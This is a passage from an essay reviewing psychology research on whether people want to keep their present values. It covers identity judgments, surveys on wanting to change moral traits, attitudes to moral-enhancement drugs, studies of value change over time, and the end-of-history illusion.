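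People also think moral improvements change who someone is. The pill that Strohminger and Nichols's participants thought would change a person most, at 74 per cent, was one that removed psychopathy, while the pill that removed empathy scored 64. In their experiment about the old friend, becoming honest or generous scored 61, less than becoming cruel (71) but more than any change in memory. *Investigating the Moral Self* cites experiments by Prinz and Nichols in which participants thought moral change, for better or worse, disrupted identity more than memory loss did. It also reports that people who score higher on a measure of psychopathy give morality less extra weight, or none, when they judge identity. Perhaps people associate identity with what they themselves care about, which for most of them includes morality.

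A conference poster by Taylor, Kalbach and Rose offers a different explanation. It describes three experiments in which the loss of a person's purpose directly affected judgments of identity, but the loss of moral character did not. One of them was about a hacker of bad character who is injured in an accident. If the poster is right, morality may matter in the other experiments only because participants think that being good is part of a person's purpose. A hacker's purpose is also much closer to a ground project than politeness is. But a poster is weak evidence against the many experiments that point to morality.

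### Whether people mean it literally

We often call someone a different person without meaning it literally. A man may say that his sister has been a different person since she retired, but he doesn't think someone else has taken her place. Philosophers distinguish numerical identity, being one and the same thing, from qualitative identity, being exactly alike. Two new coins can be exactly alike without being the same coin. A woman of sixty is the same person she was as a girl, even though she is now very different.

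Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom (2018) object that many of these experiments may have measured how similar someone seems to their old self rather than whether they are the same person. When participants say that Jim without his conscience is not the same person, they may mean only that he is now very unlike his old self. *One—But Not the Same* discusses the same problem of interpretation and lists most of the experiments above among those it concerns.

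The percentage scales seem especially open to this objection. Participants thought that a person who stopped enjoying a favourite food would change by 28 per cent, but surely none of them believed that more than a quarter of that person had ceased to exist. Strohminger and Nichols could answer that people treat survival as a matter of degree, as earlier experiments suggest and as Parfit thought they should. But we can't tell from a scale that runs from "the same" to "completely different" whether participants were thinking of partial survival or of resemblance.

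A better reply is that Tobia's question explicitly distinguished changing a lot from becoming a different person. Participants used a scale to show whether they agreed more with Art, who says that Phineas is still the same person, or with Bart, who says that the original man no longer exists. The direction of the change still affected their answers. But the average answer was on Art's side in all four groups, even when a kind man had begun to enjoy hurting people, which is roughly what Starmans and Bloom would expect.

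Tobia considers whether people who say Gage became a different person are exaggerating, as when someone says "I am not myself today". He points out that after the accident Gage still seems to be his mother's son and to owe the same taxes. He also argues that if a person's survival doesn't depend on whether they change for the better or worse, our reactions to such stories are poor evidence about survival. If it does, survival depends partly on moral facts, which few theories of personal identity allow.

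In *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts*, Knobe discusses the Gage experiment using concepts that can be applied by two different standards. A woman who is paid to do research but fakes her data is a scientist by one standard but not really a scientist by the other. "Phineas" could work similarly. The cruel man in the hospital bed is Phineas by one standard, since he has the same body and the same mother, but by the other he is no longer truly Phineas. This would explain why the direction of the change matters without implying that anyone thinks Phineas has died.

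If people meant their answers literally, many would have the Russian's reason for keeping their values, because they would think their survival depended on it. On the other readings, a woman who lost her concern for honesty would still exist, though much changed or no longer true to herself. She may dread that too, but we can't assume she dreads it as she would dread dying.

### Thinking that a change alters someone and not wanting it

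These experiments measure what people think a change would do to someone's identity, which doesn't show that they would want to avoid the change. A man who has stopped drinking may say with pride that he is a different person now. Strohminger and Nichols observe that people who take drugs that affect the mind sometimes want to change who they are. Riis and colleagues did find that people are especially reluctant to enhance traits they consider fundamental to themselves, such as kindness, but a person may refuse to become kinder because she thinks she is kind enough.

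Most of the studies also ask about other people, and we have reasons to care about other people's values that have nothing to do with wanting to keep our own. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that moral traits matter most in judgments of identity because they help us predict who will be a good friend or partner. If your friend becomes cruel, you have lost somebody you could trust. You could feel that loss without ever having wondered whether you would mind your own values changing.

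The experiment by Molouki and Bartels on what people want comes closest to supplying the missing step. Participants chose five characteristics that they most wanted to improve and five that they most wanted to stay the same. They wanted to keep 79 per cent of the moral characteristics they chose, compared with 53 per cent for personality and 32 per cent for preferences. People therefore seem keener to keep their moral traits as they are than most other things about themselves. But everyone had to fill both lists, and nobody explained their choices. In the fourth experiment, people thought the traits they expected to stay the same were already better than those they expected to improve. Someone who thinks she is already honest may list honesty as something to keep because she sees little room for improvement.

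## Whether people want to change their own values

Most of the studies closest to this question are surveys that ask only what people want to change about themselves. A woman who would rather become better organised than more honest may be attached to her honesty as it is, but she may also think she is already honest enough, or care more about keeping up with her work than about becoming a better person. She would give the same answer in each case. The surveys also mostly ask about traits rather than values, and wanting to change a trait can be a sign that someone wants to keep a value.

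### Wanting to be kinder

Many people want to change their personalities. Reynolds (2020), writing for the British Psychological Society, mentions a 2016 study in which 78 per cent of people wanted more of at least one of the Big Five traits (extraversion, emotional stability, conscientiousness, agreeableness and openness to experience). Nathan Hudson and colleagues found that this wish was widespread in a survey of about 6,800 adults. Gander and Wagner (2023), in *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?*, report that an average of 60 per cent of young adults across many countries want to change their personalities.

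In their own research, Gander and Wagner asked about 24 "character strengths", positive traits such as kindness, bravery and love of learning. They surveyed 2,792 German-speaking adults who had signed up for an online programme to increase their well-being, and 6,787 English speakers who had taken a free test of their strengths. People rated how much they wanted to change each strength on a five-point scale from −2 (much less of it) to 2 (much more), with 0 meaning no change. On average they wanted more of all 24, and only a few people wanted less of any.

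These answers suggest that people don't want to stay exactly as they are, but they are very weak evidence about whether people want to change their values. A father who snaps at his children and wants to be more patient already thinks that patience matters. If he succeeds, he will still care about the same things.

Roccas, Sagiv and colleagues (2014), in *Integrating content and structure aspects of the self*, did ask about values directly. In one of their studies, 99 high school students reported their values, their traits and how far they wished to change each. The students' values predicted their wish to change their traits, but their traits did not predict a wish to change their values. A lazy student who values achievement might want to become hardworking, for example, but her laziness would not make her want to care less about achievement. (With so few students, the study could have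 missed a weak effect in that direction.)

We would expect this if people use their values to judge the rest of themselves. It fits the idea that people are attached to their values, but it could also happen without that attachment. The student may only have noticed that she isn't achieving much, without ever asking herself whether she wants to go on valuing achievement.

Gander and Wagner found one trait, spirituality, that seems to behave like a value. For most strengths, the less people had, the more they wanted to increase it. In both surveys, spirituality was the exception. The more spiritual people were, the more they wanted to increase it, and people with little spirituality rarely wanted more. People who aren't spiritual probably don't feel that anything is missing, whereas someone can easily lack perseverance and wish he had it.

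They also cite earlier research with a similar result for a less attractive trait. People who scored higher on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others, tended to want more of it than people who scored lower. If people were attached only to having good values, as some of the experiments on identity might suggest, we would expect the most manipulative people to be the keenest to change. Perhaps they are attached to their own outlook even though others think badly of it. But they may just have found that manipulating people works, in which case their reason for staying manipulative is instrumental.

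### How far people's values fall short of their ideals

In three other studies of a total of 337 students, Roccas and colleagues compared the students' actual traits and values with their ideal ones. The gaps were smaller for values than for traits. Taken at face value, this means that people are more satisfied with their values than with their traits.

It would be odd if students' actual and ideal values were far apart. A student uses her values to judge which traits would be ideal, and she has to use those same values to judge which values would be ideal. If she cares a great deal about honesty and very little about wealth, she will naturally say that this is how she ought to be. On Lewis's account, valuing something is desiring to desire it, so it is hard to see how there could be much of a gap. A student might still report one if she feels that in practice she puts her grades before her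 friends and wishes she didn't.

A small gap is therefore weak evidence of attachment. We would find one both in a student who would fight to keep her values whatever anyone said and in a student who would gladly change hers for a good argument but hasn't heard one yet.

In an experiment with 80 students, Roccas and colleagues led some to think of personal characteristics as easy to change and others to think of them as hard to change. The students saw their values as less changeable than their traits. This could by itself explain why somebody expresses little wish to change her values, since people don't usually wish for things they think are impossible. A mother who can't imagine ceasing to care about her children, for example, has no reason to consider whether she would want to.

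In a final experiment, 172 students received feedback on either their values or their traits, saying that these were either unusual or much like other people's. Hearing that their values were unique affected the students' self-esteem, but hearing the same about their traits did not. So people seem to have some personal stake in their values that they don't have in their traits, which supports the idea that they are attached to their values. But a student whose self-esteem depends on how unusual her values are cares about how she compares with others, which could give her a reason to change her values whenever other people changed theirs.

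### Why moral improvement comes low on the list

The largest body of evidence is about moral traits. In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, Sun and Goodwin (2020) asked 800 participants to rate their own traits and say how much they wanted to change each one. They also asked 958 people who knew the participants well to rate them and say how much they wanted the participants to change. According to the blog post *I'm Morally Good Enough Already, Thanks!* (2019), the participants were psychology undergraduates, and the moral traits included fairness and having a "strong moral character". The other traits included energy and intellectual curiosity.

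The students wanted less change in traits such as honesty, compassion and fairness than in traits such as anxiety, sociability and productiveness. This was still true when Sun and Goodwin controlled for the levels of the traits that people already had. It is tempting to conclude that the students were attached to their moral character, but a little algebra shows why that would be too quick. Suppose someone rates herself at A on some trait and would ideally be at I. Let b be how much she cares about closing the gap, and k her reluctance to alter herself in that respect. Her wish to change is then roughly

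W = b(I − A) − k.

W is lower if she is satisfied (I − A is small), if the trait is a low priority for her (b is small), or if she is attached to herself as she is (k is large).

Controlling for people's current levels (A) does not control for their ideal levels (I). A student who rates herself 4 out of 5 on both fairness and sociability may think she is fair enough but want to be a 5 in sociability. So even after the adjustment, she may want less change in fairness than in sociability only because she is more satisfied with her fairness.

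People who knew the students also wanted less change in the students' moral traits than in their other traits, which is further evidence against attachment as the main explanation. If a man doesn't particularly want his flatmate to become more honest, that can't be because he is trying to preserve his own values. He might be fond of his flatmate as he is, but it seems more likely that he thinks his flatmate is honest enough, or that he has more pressing complaints about him, and the flatmate may think the same about himself.

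Satisfaction probably isn't the whole explanation either. Gander and Wagner cite evidence that people generally want to change most where they rate themselves lowest, but that this tendency is weaker for moral traits. If satisfaction were the only reason people didn't want to become more honest, those who thought themselves dishonest should have been about as keen to improve as those who thought themselves lazy.

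The formula helps distinguish the remaining explanations. Suppose everyone's ideal is 5 and b is 0.8 for productiveness. Ignoring k, someone who rates herself at 2 has a wish to change of 2.4, and someone at 4 has a wish of 0.8, a difference of 1.6. If b is only 0.3 for honesty, the wishes are 0.9 and 0.3, a difference of 0.6. If b is 0.8 for honesty too, but everyone has an additional reluctance k of 0.5, the wishes are 1.9 and 0.3. Both are lower than for productiveness, but the difference is still 1.6. So a low priority for morality would weaken the link between people's current level and their wish to change, but an equal attachment in everyone would not.

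The calculation assumes that people have the same ideal, which may be false. Perhaps less honest people also think honesty matters less, as people who aren't spiritual see little point in spirituality. Then their ideal would be lower too, and they would have little wish to improve even if, by other people's standards, they weren't especially satisfied. This possibility is more interesting for the question about values, because it would mean that people judge their honesty by values that have adjusted to it, or that they became as honest as their values required. Neither explanation requires them to want to keep those values.

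In *What's In It for Me?* (2025), Jonathan Berman and Jessie Sun tested several explanations for why people give moral improvement low priority, in four studies with 966 people in Britain. A London Business School article about the research, also titled *What's in it for me?*, describes an "identity-continuity hypothesis" that people don't want to change their core traits because that would fundamentally change who they are. Of the explanations, this is the closest to attachment to one's own values. Others were that people think moral traits are harder to change, that they see less room for improvement in them, that improving them does less to improve other traits, and that it does less for their own well-being.

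Berman and Sun asked participants to imagine changing one aspect of themselves enough to make a noticeable difference in their daily lives, and to judge how improving one trait would affect another. They found that people wanted moral improvement less than other improvements because they thought they were already highly moral, and because they thought other improvements would do more for their happiness and goals. The difference wasn't explained by how hard people thought moral improvement would be or how causally central they thought moral traits were.

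These results favour satisfaction and low priority over attachment, but they don't rule attachment out. A trait is causally central if changing it would change many others. The honest woman might dread losing her concern for honesty even if she thought her other traits would stay the same, and asking how one trait affects another wouldn't reveal that dread. The participants were also thinking about improvements. Berman suggests that people consider it really bad to fall below a certain moral level but feel no obligation to rise above it. Someone who thinks this way could be appalled at becoming less honest while being indifferent to becoming more so.

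The finding about goals is also less selfish than it sounds. Suppose the woman who runs the shelter for homeless people says that she would rather become more efficient than more compassionate, because it would help her more with her goals. One of her goals is to find beds for everyone by nightfall. She already cares enough to lie awake over it, and what she lacks is a working rota. By putting efficiency first she acts on her concern for the residents, even though a questionnaire would count her as someone who gives morality a low priority. (Participants also said that other improvements would do more for their happiness, which is harder to explain in this way.)

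Gander and Wagner's surveys support much the same conclusion. People were less keen than average to increase strengths such as honesty, kindness and fairness, and keener than average to increase others such as self-regulation, hope and zest (an energetic enthusiasm for life). For each standard deviation by which a strength was more closely associated with moral character, people's desire to increase it was 0.14 standard deviations lower in the first survey and 0.09 lower in the second. For association with well-being, the desire was 0.23 and 0.11 higher. When Gander and Wagner included both associations in one analysis, only well-being still mattered. But the moral strengths tended to be less closely related to well-being, and with only 24 strengths it is hard to separate the two influences, so morality may still matter somewhat.

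In the first survey, 1,018 people then chose one strength to work on for eight weeks, from the five they had said they most wanted to increase. If all strengths were equally popular, about 4 per cent would have chosen each. Self-regulation was chosen by 16 per cent, zest by 14 per cent and hope by 12 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for honesty, 1 per cent for kindness and less than 1 per cent for fairness. These choices are better evidence than most because they had consequences. But people who join a programme to increase their well-being are likely to choose what they think will make them happier, and choosing hope over fairness doesn't mean refusing to become fairer.

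If people are mostly satisfied with their morals, that may be because they misjudge them. Gander and Wagner also obtained ratings of the participants from 1,739 partners, friends and relatives. The correlation between these ratings and the participants' own was only 0.17 for honesty, the lowest for any of the strengths, compared with 0.61 for spirituality. A man who wrongly believes that he is very honest will see no reason to change, so his contentment shouldn't count as evidence that he is attached to his values.

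Some people want to become more moral, or will at least name a way to do so when asked. Sun, Wilt and colleagues (2024) asked 1,818 people to describe one change they could make to become more moral. People most often wanted to be more compassionate, and they described doing good things more often than giving up bad ones. Their motivation depended most on how much they believed the change would improve their own well-being. According to Washington University in St. Louis' interview with Sun, *Motivations for taking the moral high ground*, nearly half were most motivated to change for their own sake, and 16 per cent for the sake of their family.

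Almost none of this has to involve a change in values. A man who wants to be more compassionate because he keeps forgetting to ring his lonely uncle already cares about his uncle. Someone who wants to be more compassionate because compassionate people seem happier may also only want better habits. If he wanted to start caring about people he is now indifferent to, he would be more like Callard's music student, who wants to acquire a new value. If he wanted this only to be happier, he would be treating his values as means, like the pleasure-seeker who takes a pill to become generous. As PsyPost notes, the participants described improvements they felt motivated to make, not ones they were already trying to make, so it is unclear how much they would do about them.

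### Changing oneself with a drug

Most of these surveys don't specify how the change would happen. Surveys on moral enhancement do specify a method, usually a drug, and people often dislike it. In an experiment reported in *Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement. Evidence that Means Matter Morally* (Specker, Schermer and Reiner, 2017), 293 Americans read about a 13-year-old bully who could join a four-week programme to increase his empathy. Some read that the programme consisted of a daily pill, and others that it consisted of a daily video game. The story described both as equally safe and effective.

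Participants rated how willing they would be to join the programme themselves, from 0 to 100. The average was 39 points lower for the pill than for the game, a difference of 1.13 standard deviations. If people wanted above all to keep their present level of empathy, they should have objected to the game as well, because it was supposed to change them just as much. They seem to have objected mainly to the pill, which people could refuse because they distrust pills, not because they want to keep their values.

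Specker and colleagues also asked people to explain their views about the bully. In the 202 comments that called the programme a bad idea, people objected to using drugs (34 per cent), for instance because nothing was medically wrong with the boy, called the programme superficial (18 per cent), doubted that it would work (16 per cent), or wanted to try something else first (15 per cent). The worry that the boy would no longer be himself was not among the most common objections. But few parents would mind if their son stopped wanting to bully others, and people might raise this worry more often if they had to explain why they would refuse the pill themselves.

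Budić, Galjak and Rakić (2021) come closer to measuring such worries in *What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters*. They gave 337 people in Serbia a questionnaire on improving morality by medical means and looked for groups of questions that people tended to answer alike. One group, which they named "fear of change", combined objections to the means with concerns about free will, identity and tradition, and accounted for 16 per cent of the variation in the answers. People who scored high on it were much less comfortable with enhancement in general.

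The question most strongly related to this group was whether moral enhancement is unethical because its means are, even though the group's name suggests attachment. People who dislike the means also tend to worry about identity, so we can't tell from the survey how many would still object if the means were harmless and natural. The respondents were also volunteers, and more than a third had advanced degrees.

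The strongest evidence for attachment comes from *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008), which reports four studies of whether young, healthy people would take drugs to enhance their own social, emotional and cognitive traits. Because every enhancement was a drug, a general distrust of drugs can't explain why people were more reluctant about some than others. People first rated how fundamental 19 traits were to personal identity. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) gives the ranking, apparently from least to most fundamental. The first 16 were, in order: reflexes, rote memory, wakefulness, foreign language ability, mathematical ability, memory for events, concentration, musical ability, absent-mindedness, self-control, creativity, recovering from emotional upsets, being relaxed, social comfort, motivation and mood. The last three,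 apparently the most fundamental, were self-confidence, empathy and finally kindness.

People were much more reluctant to take a drug to enhance traits they thought more fundamental. According to Overcoming Bias' *Improved Cores Unwanted*, few wanted to improve their empathy, self-confidence or self-control, while more wanted better rote memory, wakefulness or mathematical ability. A commenter on that post called it misleading. The concern people mentioned most was authenticity, as they feared the drug would change who they were.

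Satisfaction could explain some of this. If most people think they are already highly moral, they won't see much point in a drug for kindness. Satisfaction less convincingly explains reluctance to enhance self-control or self-confidence, which plenty of young people would like more of. Self-regulation was the most popular choice in Gander and Wagner's training programme, yet Riis and colleagues' participants were apparently reluctant to get something very similar from a drug. The two groups were different people recruited for different purposes, but the contrast suggests that someone can want to change a trait without wanting to use a drug to do it.

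Moral disapproval doesn't explain the reluctance well either. How morally acceptable people found an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it. Someone might think a drug for social comfort is acceptable for others and still decline it. Her reason would be about herself, as we would expect if she were attached to who she is.

But Riis and colleagues also found that an advertising slogan could remove the effect. When the slogan presented a drug as enabling people to be themselves rather than enhancing them, people became more interested in drugs for fundamental traits and no longer preferred drugs for less fundamental ones. The slogan didn't change what the drug would do to the trait, so if people had been attached to their present level of social comfort, they should have been just as reluctant to change it under either description.

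People seem to have wanted to remain themselves, and to have accepted a large change in a fundamental trait if they could see it as bringing out who they already were. This fits well with the belief that everyone has a good true self. A shy man who thinks his shyness hides his real character can take the drug and feel that he has lost nothing. Someone who thinks the same about his selfishness might feel this way too, even though the drug could really change his values. He would then care more about which values he believes are really his than about which values he has now.

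Kindness and empathy are also the only listed traits that are close to moral values. Self-confidence and mood rank just below them, but hardly anyone judges other things by their own mood. Someone who refuses a drug for self-confidence may want to keep feeling the way they are used to, and the same wish could explain much of the reluctance about kindness.

However, an increase in kindness can threaten a person's values even if she values kindness. A doctor may care about both her patients and the novel she writes before work, and suspect that if she felt every patient's distress twice as strongly, she would stop writing. A drug that did this would strengthen one thing she cares about at the expense of another, so her priorities would change even though she would lose nothing that people normally call a virtue. If she refuses it, she may be protecting the novel, or she may want to remain someone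 who cares about both. She could find out which by asking herself whether she would still refuse if the novel were finished.

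## How people see their past and future value changes

Most people's values shift somewhat over the years. If someone knew they would care about quite different things in twenty years and calmly accepted it, that would be some evidence that not everyone wants to keep their values. But most people don't seem to expect such changes, so their calm is harder to interpret.

### How much adults' values change

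Psychologists usually measure the stability of values by giving people Schwartz's questionnaire twice and correlating the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 for security would mean that people ranked in the same order both times by how much they cared about security. Bardi, Lee and colleagues, in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, cite earlier research in which these correlations were around 0.9 over a month and 0.6 over two years, among people who had not gone through any particular life change. In their own sample of 135 Australian adults, the correlations over two years were lower, from 0.26 to 0.58 depending on the value, though their use of a different questionnaire may explain part of the difference. Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *Value incoherence precedes value change*, cite later research that found adults' values highly stable, unlike those of children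 and adolescents.

A correlation that psychologists call high still leaves room for a good deal of change. Suppose that the correlation for security over two years is 0.6 and that the scores follow a normal distribution. If we pick two people at random, there is about a 30 per cent chance that the one who cared more about security at first will be the one who cares less two years later. Some of these reversals happen only because questionnaires are imprecise. If σ is the standard deviation of the scores (a measure of how widely people differ) and r is the correlation, the standard deviation of people's changes is

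σ√(2(1 − r)),

provided that the scores are equally spread out both times. This is 0.89σ over two years, when r is 0.6, and 0.45σ over a month, when r is 0.9. Values probably hardly change in a month, so we can treat the second figure as noise. Subtracting its square from the square of the first leaves real changes with a standard deviation of about 0.77σ. By this estimate, the changes people undergo in two years are not much smaller than the differences between one person and another. The estimate would be lower if adults' values are as stable as the later research suggests, and probably lower still for the values people care about most, which Lake, Bardi and colleagues found to be the most stable.

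The correlation also doesn't measure any change that everyone shares. If everybody in a town came to care one point less about helping others, their ranking on that value would stay the same and the correlation would be 1. Bardi and colleagues found a milder case among 811 teenagers in and around Germany over a school year. The correlations were between 0.58 and 0.68, but on average the teenagers came to care less about benevolence (concern for the people close to them) and universalism (concern for everyone else), and more about power and achievement.

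In all four studies, Bardi and colleagues found that when a value became more important to someone, compatible values tended to become slightly more important too, and conflicting values less important. A woman who grows more ambitious after a promotion may therefore come to care relatively less about other people, even though nothing has made her doubt that they matter. If she thinks of the change only as becoming more ambitious, she may not notice that she is losing anything.

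Values changed more among the Australian adults who had been through more upheaval, such as a bereavement or a change of job. The correlation was 0.25, so upheaval accounted for only about 6 per cent of the differences in how much people's values changed, and age accounted for even less. People would find it hard to predict from this how much their own values will change, let alone in which direction.

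These figures describe changes in the relative importance people say their values have. Such changes are smaller than losing a fundamental value, and some may be temporary. Bardi and colleagues mention research finding that the importance people placed on security rose after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and later returned to its earlier level.

### The end-of-history illusion

People seem to think that most of the change in their values has already happened. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, recruited 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 through the website of a French television programme about happiness. Everyone rated how important ten of Schwartz's values were to them. Half then answered again as they would have ten years earlier, and half as they expected to ten years later. The researchers calculated the average absolute difference between each person's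 two sets of ratings.

They then compared people's predictions with the memories of people ten years older. For example, they compared how much 30-year-olds expected to change by 40 with how much 40-year-olds thought they had changed since 30. People predicted much less change than those ten years older reported. The standardised effect was −0.46, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 0.9 standard deviations between the two groups. There should be no gap on average if people foresee and remember change accurately and the two groups are otherwise alike. The same calculation gives a gap of about 0.3 for personality and 0.4 for preferences, such as favourite foods and hobbies, which Quoidbach and colleagues studied in separate samples. The gap for values was smaller among older people but remained among those over 50.

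They call this the end-of-history illusion, but a gap between two groups doesn't prove that the younger group is wrong. Jarrett (2013) objects in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* that the study of values had no data on real change. The older people may have exaggerated how much they had changed. The two groups were also describing different decades, and the one the older people remembered might have been more eventful.

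Jarrett also points out that people may expect to change without knowing in which direction. Suppose a woman rates security at 5 and thinks she is equally likely to rate it at 4 or 6 in ten years. If she has to predict one number, her best guess is 5, so researchers would record a predicted change of 0, even though she expects to change by one point and would later report that change. This gap between predicted and reported change would appear even if everyone judged their chances of changing accurately.

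Quoidbach and colleagues answered some of these objections for personality. They asked another 1,163 people how much they had "changed as a person" over the last ten years and how much they would change over the next ten, which avoids the problem of direction. People still reported more past change than they predicted for the future. The researchers also used a separate survey that had measured the personalities of 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. On an index where 1 would mean no change, the Americans' actual change was 0.52, while the French participants' remembered change was 0.51 and their predicted change was 0.65. The memories therefore look accurate, and the predictions seem to underestimate change. But the two surveys used different questionnaires in different countries, and the researchers did not run these checks for values.

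### Following the same people

In *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) tracked changes in the same people over time, including changes in their values. They surveyed each participant twice. The surveys were a year apart for 155 American college students and four months apart for 203 students who were about to graduate. In the first survey, participants rated their values and predicted how they would rate them in the second. In the second, they rated their values again and tried to remember their original answers.

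Averaged over the measures of values, personality and quiz performance, participants predicted slightly less change than they later remembered (a difference of 0.18 standard deviations), as the French study would suggest. But both their predictions and their memories fell well short of the actual change, by 0.72 and 0.51 standard deviations respectively. So if these students are typical, the older people in the French study had probably not exaggerated their past changes and may have forgotten some of them.

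Some of this shortfall may be an artefact. The actual change is the difference between answers a person gave months apart, and people answer a little differently each time even if they haven't changed. People give a prediction or a memory alongside their current rating, so the two will differ less by chance. The one measure that didn't show the pattern was a ten-question personality test, which was more consistent over two weeks than the five-question test (a correlation of 0.92 against 0.80). We would expect this if random variation explained part of the effect. The values questionnaire had only one question for each value, so it was probably not very precise either.

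Molouki and colleagues also looked at the direction of change. They asked a separate group of 100 people how they would feel about becoming higher or lower on each characteristic. This group welcomed an increase in all the values except conformity, and disliked a decrease, so the researchers counted increases as improvements. The study's participants predicted more improvement than took place, mainly because those who declined had hardly anticipated it. This was true of both values and personality.

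People who expect to improve can't think they have finished changing. They seem to have trouble imagining that they will get worse, which would include caring less about things they now care about. But the result for values is hard to interpret because of how the researchers averaged the ratings. A student who came to care two points more about power and two points less about benevolence would count as unchanged overall, although her friends might think she had become much worse. A student who merely rated everything higher would count as improved.

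Quoidbach and colleagues suggest two possible causes of the illusion. People may be reluctant to consider changing because they believe their present values are admirable, or they may find change hard to imagine and conclude that it is unlikely. Only the first explanation involves anything like attachment, and even then people might be attached to having good values rather than to keeping their own. Jarrett objects that this explanation ignores how many people are full of self-doubt. Molouki and colleagues' finding fits it better, since people who admired their values would be slower to imagine decline than improvement. But decline might also be harder to imagine because people plan to improve and hardly ever plan to get worse.

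### Expecting other people to come round

Many people also expect the rest of the world to move towards their present views. In *The Belief in a Favorable Future*, Rogers, Moore and Norton (2017) asked 254 Americans what they thought about nine topics, from abortion to soft drinks, and how they expected public opinion to change. On every topic, people tended to expect their own side to gain support. Among those who wanted legal abortion to be easier to get, 91 per cent thought more Americans would want this in 20 years, compared with 47 per cent of those who wanted it to be harder.

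People overestimate how many others agree with them, and Rogers and colleagues found that they expect even more people to agree in the future. In a survey of 602 people, Donald Trump's supporters estimated that 49 per cent of the participants supported him and that 57 per cent would in a year's time. His opponents estimated that 37 per cent supported him and that only 29 per cent would a year later. The researchers found a similar tendency in China, Japan and Britain, but no reliable overall effect in the Netherlands.

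One experiment suggests that people expect others to come to share their view because they think it is correct and that others will discover this in time. Rogers and colleagues asked 277 people which of two mobile phone systems they preferred. Some then wrote about why a sensible person might share their preference, which made them see it as more objective, and others wrote about why a sensible person might prefer the other system. In the first group, 85 per cent expected their preferred system to be the more popular one in five years, compared with 70 per cent in the second.

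These questions were about other people, and a preference for a phone is very different from a fundamental value. But someone who believes that sensible people are gradually coming to agree with her has little reason to expect her own views to change. This could contribute to the end-of-history illusion, particularly among people who regard their values as objectively right. A woman who is sure that cruelty to animals is wrong may not expect to change her mind because she can't imagine what could change it.

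Rogers and colleagues suggest that such beliefs may make people less vigilant against backsliding. They tested a related idea by sending fundraising emails for a Democratic candidate for governor of Florida to 660,542 people. Half of the emails said that Democrats were leading in a new poll, by 44 to 40, and half said that they were losing, by 41 to 42. Of those who read that their side was ahead, 145 gave money, compared with 196 of those who read that it was behind. The people who gave nothing had not stopped caring who won, as far as anyone knows. (The losing message also described a closer race, so some people may have given because they thought that their money was more likely to matter.)

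### Looking back on past selves

People tend to be critical of who they used to be. In *From chump to champ*, Wilson and Ross (2001) report six studies of how people judge their earlier selves. Participants rated their distant past selves less favourably than their present ones, even where ratings from the earlier time showed that they had not improved. They also thought they had improved more than their siblings and acquaintances over the same period. Wilson and Ross argue that people criticise their distant past selves to feel good about their present ones. As they predicted, the tendency was stronger for attributes people considered important.

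Baldwin, Alves and Unkelbach (2024), in *A Cognitive–Ecological Approach to Temporal Self-Appraisals*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on self-flattery. They assume that good qualities are more common than bad ones but less varied. Most people are reasonably friendly and reliable, for example, but one is vain, another lazy and a third jealous. The qualities people share with their younger selves will therefore mostly be good, while the ones that differ will more often be bad. People also tend to keep their good qualities and lose some of their bad ones, so when they think about how they used to be different, they will think mainly of faults. Six experiments with a total of 1,796 people supported these predictions, and the researchers found no evidence that people were trying to see themselves in a better light.

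If they are right, a low opinion of one's past self need not come from satisfaction with the change or a wish to defend one's present values. Not everyone has such a low opinion, either. *Distinguishing Positive and Negative Self-Evaluations in Age Differences in Possible Selves* compares 82 high school students with 60 older people. The students thought they had improved over the past ten years, while the older people thought they had been better before. But both groups were rating their personalities, and an older man who thinks he has become less energetic may be content with how his values have changed.

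### Why people may not resist a change they would mind

Someone who doesn't expect her values to change has little reason to guard them, even if she would hate to lose them. When the donor thought she had a one in five chance of losing interest in her charity, she had reason to forgo up to $3,000 to rule it out. If she thinks the chance is only one in fifty, the most she has reason to forgo is $300. She cares about blind people as much as before, and a change would be just as bad by her present values, but she might decide that a trust isn't worth the lawyer's fee.

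The same is true if she wants to keep her values for their own sake. People don't guard against losses they don't expect, even of things they value. So if someone takes no precautions and never worries about what she will care about in twenty years, she isn't necessarily indifferent to keeping her values. She may just be confident that they will last, and if the studies are right, she is probably too confident.

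People seem to rely on this confidence when they spend money. In a study of 170 Americans, Quoidbach and colleagues asked some how much they would pay today to see their current favourite band in ten years, and others how much they would pay to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago play in the coming week. The average answers were $129 and $80. Jarrett doubts that the comparison is fair, since people may have heard the old band's disappointing later albums or already been to several of its concerts. But if people expect their tastes to last, they may make commitments that suit their present values without meaning to protect those values. For example, a young couple might buy a remote farmhouse because they love solitude, without trying to make sure that they always will.

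### Judging a change by the values it produced

Suppose that at 22 Daniel cares about composing great music and despises comfort. At 45 he cares mainly about his family and his garden, and he says he has grown up. His approval is sincere, but he is judging the change by the values it gave him. At 22 he would probably have called it selling out. His sister gave up a quiet life at 30 to become a composer, and she is just as pleased with how she has changed. We can infer very little from their approval about whether either of them would have welcomed the change beforehand.

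Suppose that 95 per cent of people who would have welcomed a change in their values approve of it afterwards, and that 85 per cent of those who would have dreaded it do too, because by then they have the new values. If we first thought Daniel equally likely to have welcomed or dreaded the change in advance, learning that he now approves should raise our estimate that he would have welcomed it from 50 per cent to only about 53. Regret would have been stronger evidence, because only 5 per cent of those who would have welcomed the change regret it, compared with 15 per cent of those who would have dreaded it. If Daniel regretted the change, we should think it three times as likely that he would have dreaded it as that he would have welcomed it.

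Daniel may not accurately remember what he valued at 22. Pettigrew would give the young composer's values some weight in a decision, which requires knowing what they were. Molouki and colleagues' participants underestimated how much they had changed after only four months or a year. If Daniel does the same over 23 years, he may believe that he always wanted a family most of all and that composing was a phase. He would then see no lost value to regret.

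People who don't regret a past change in their values may still want to keep their values for their own sake. Someone who always wants to keep her current values might resist a change at 25, fail to prevent it, and be just as determined at 50 not to change back. If a researcher interviewed her only at 50, she would say that she was glad to have changed and hoped to stay as she was.

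## Whether people protect their present values from later change

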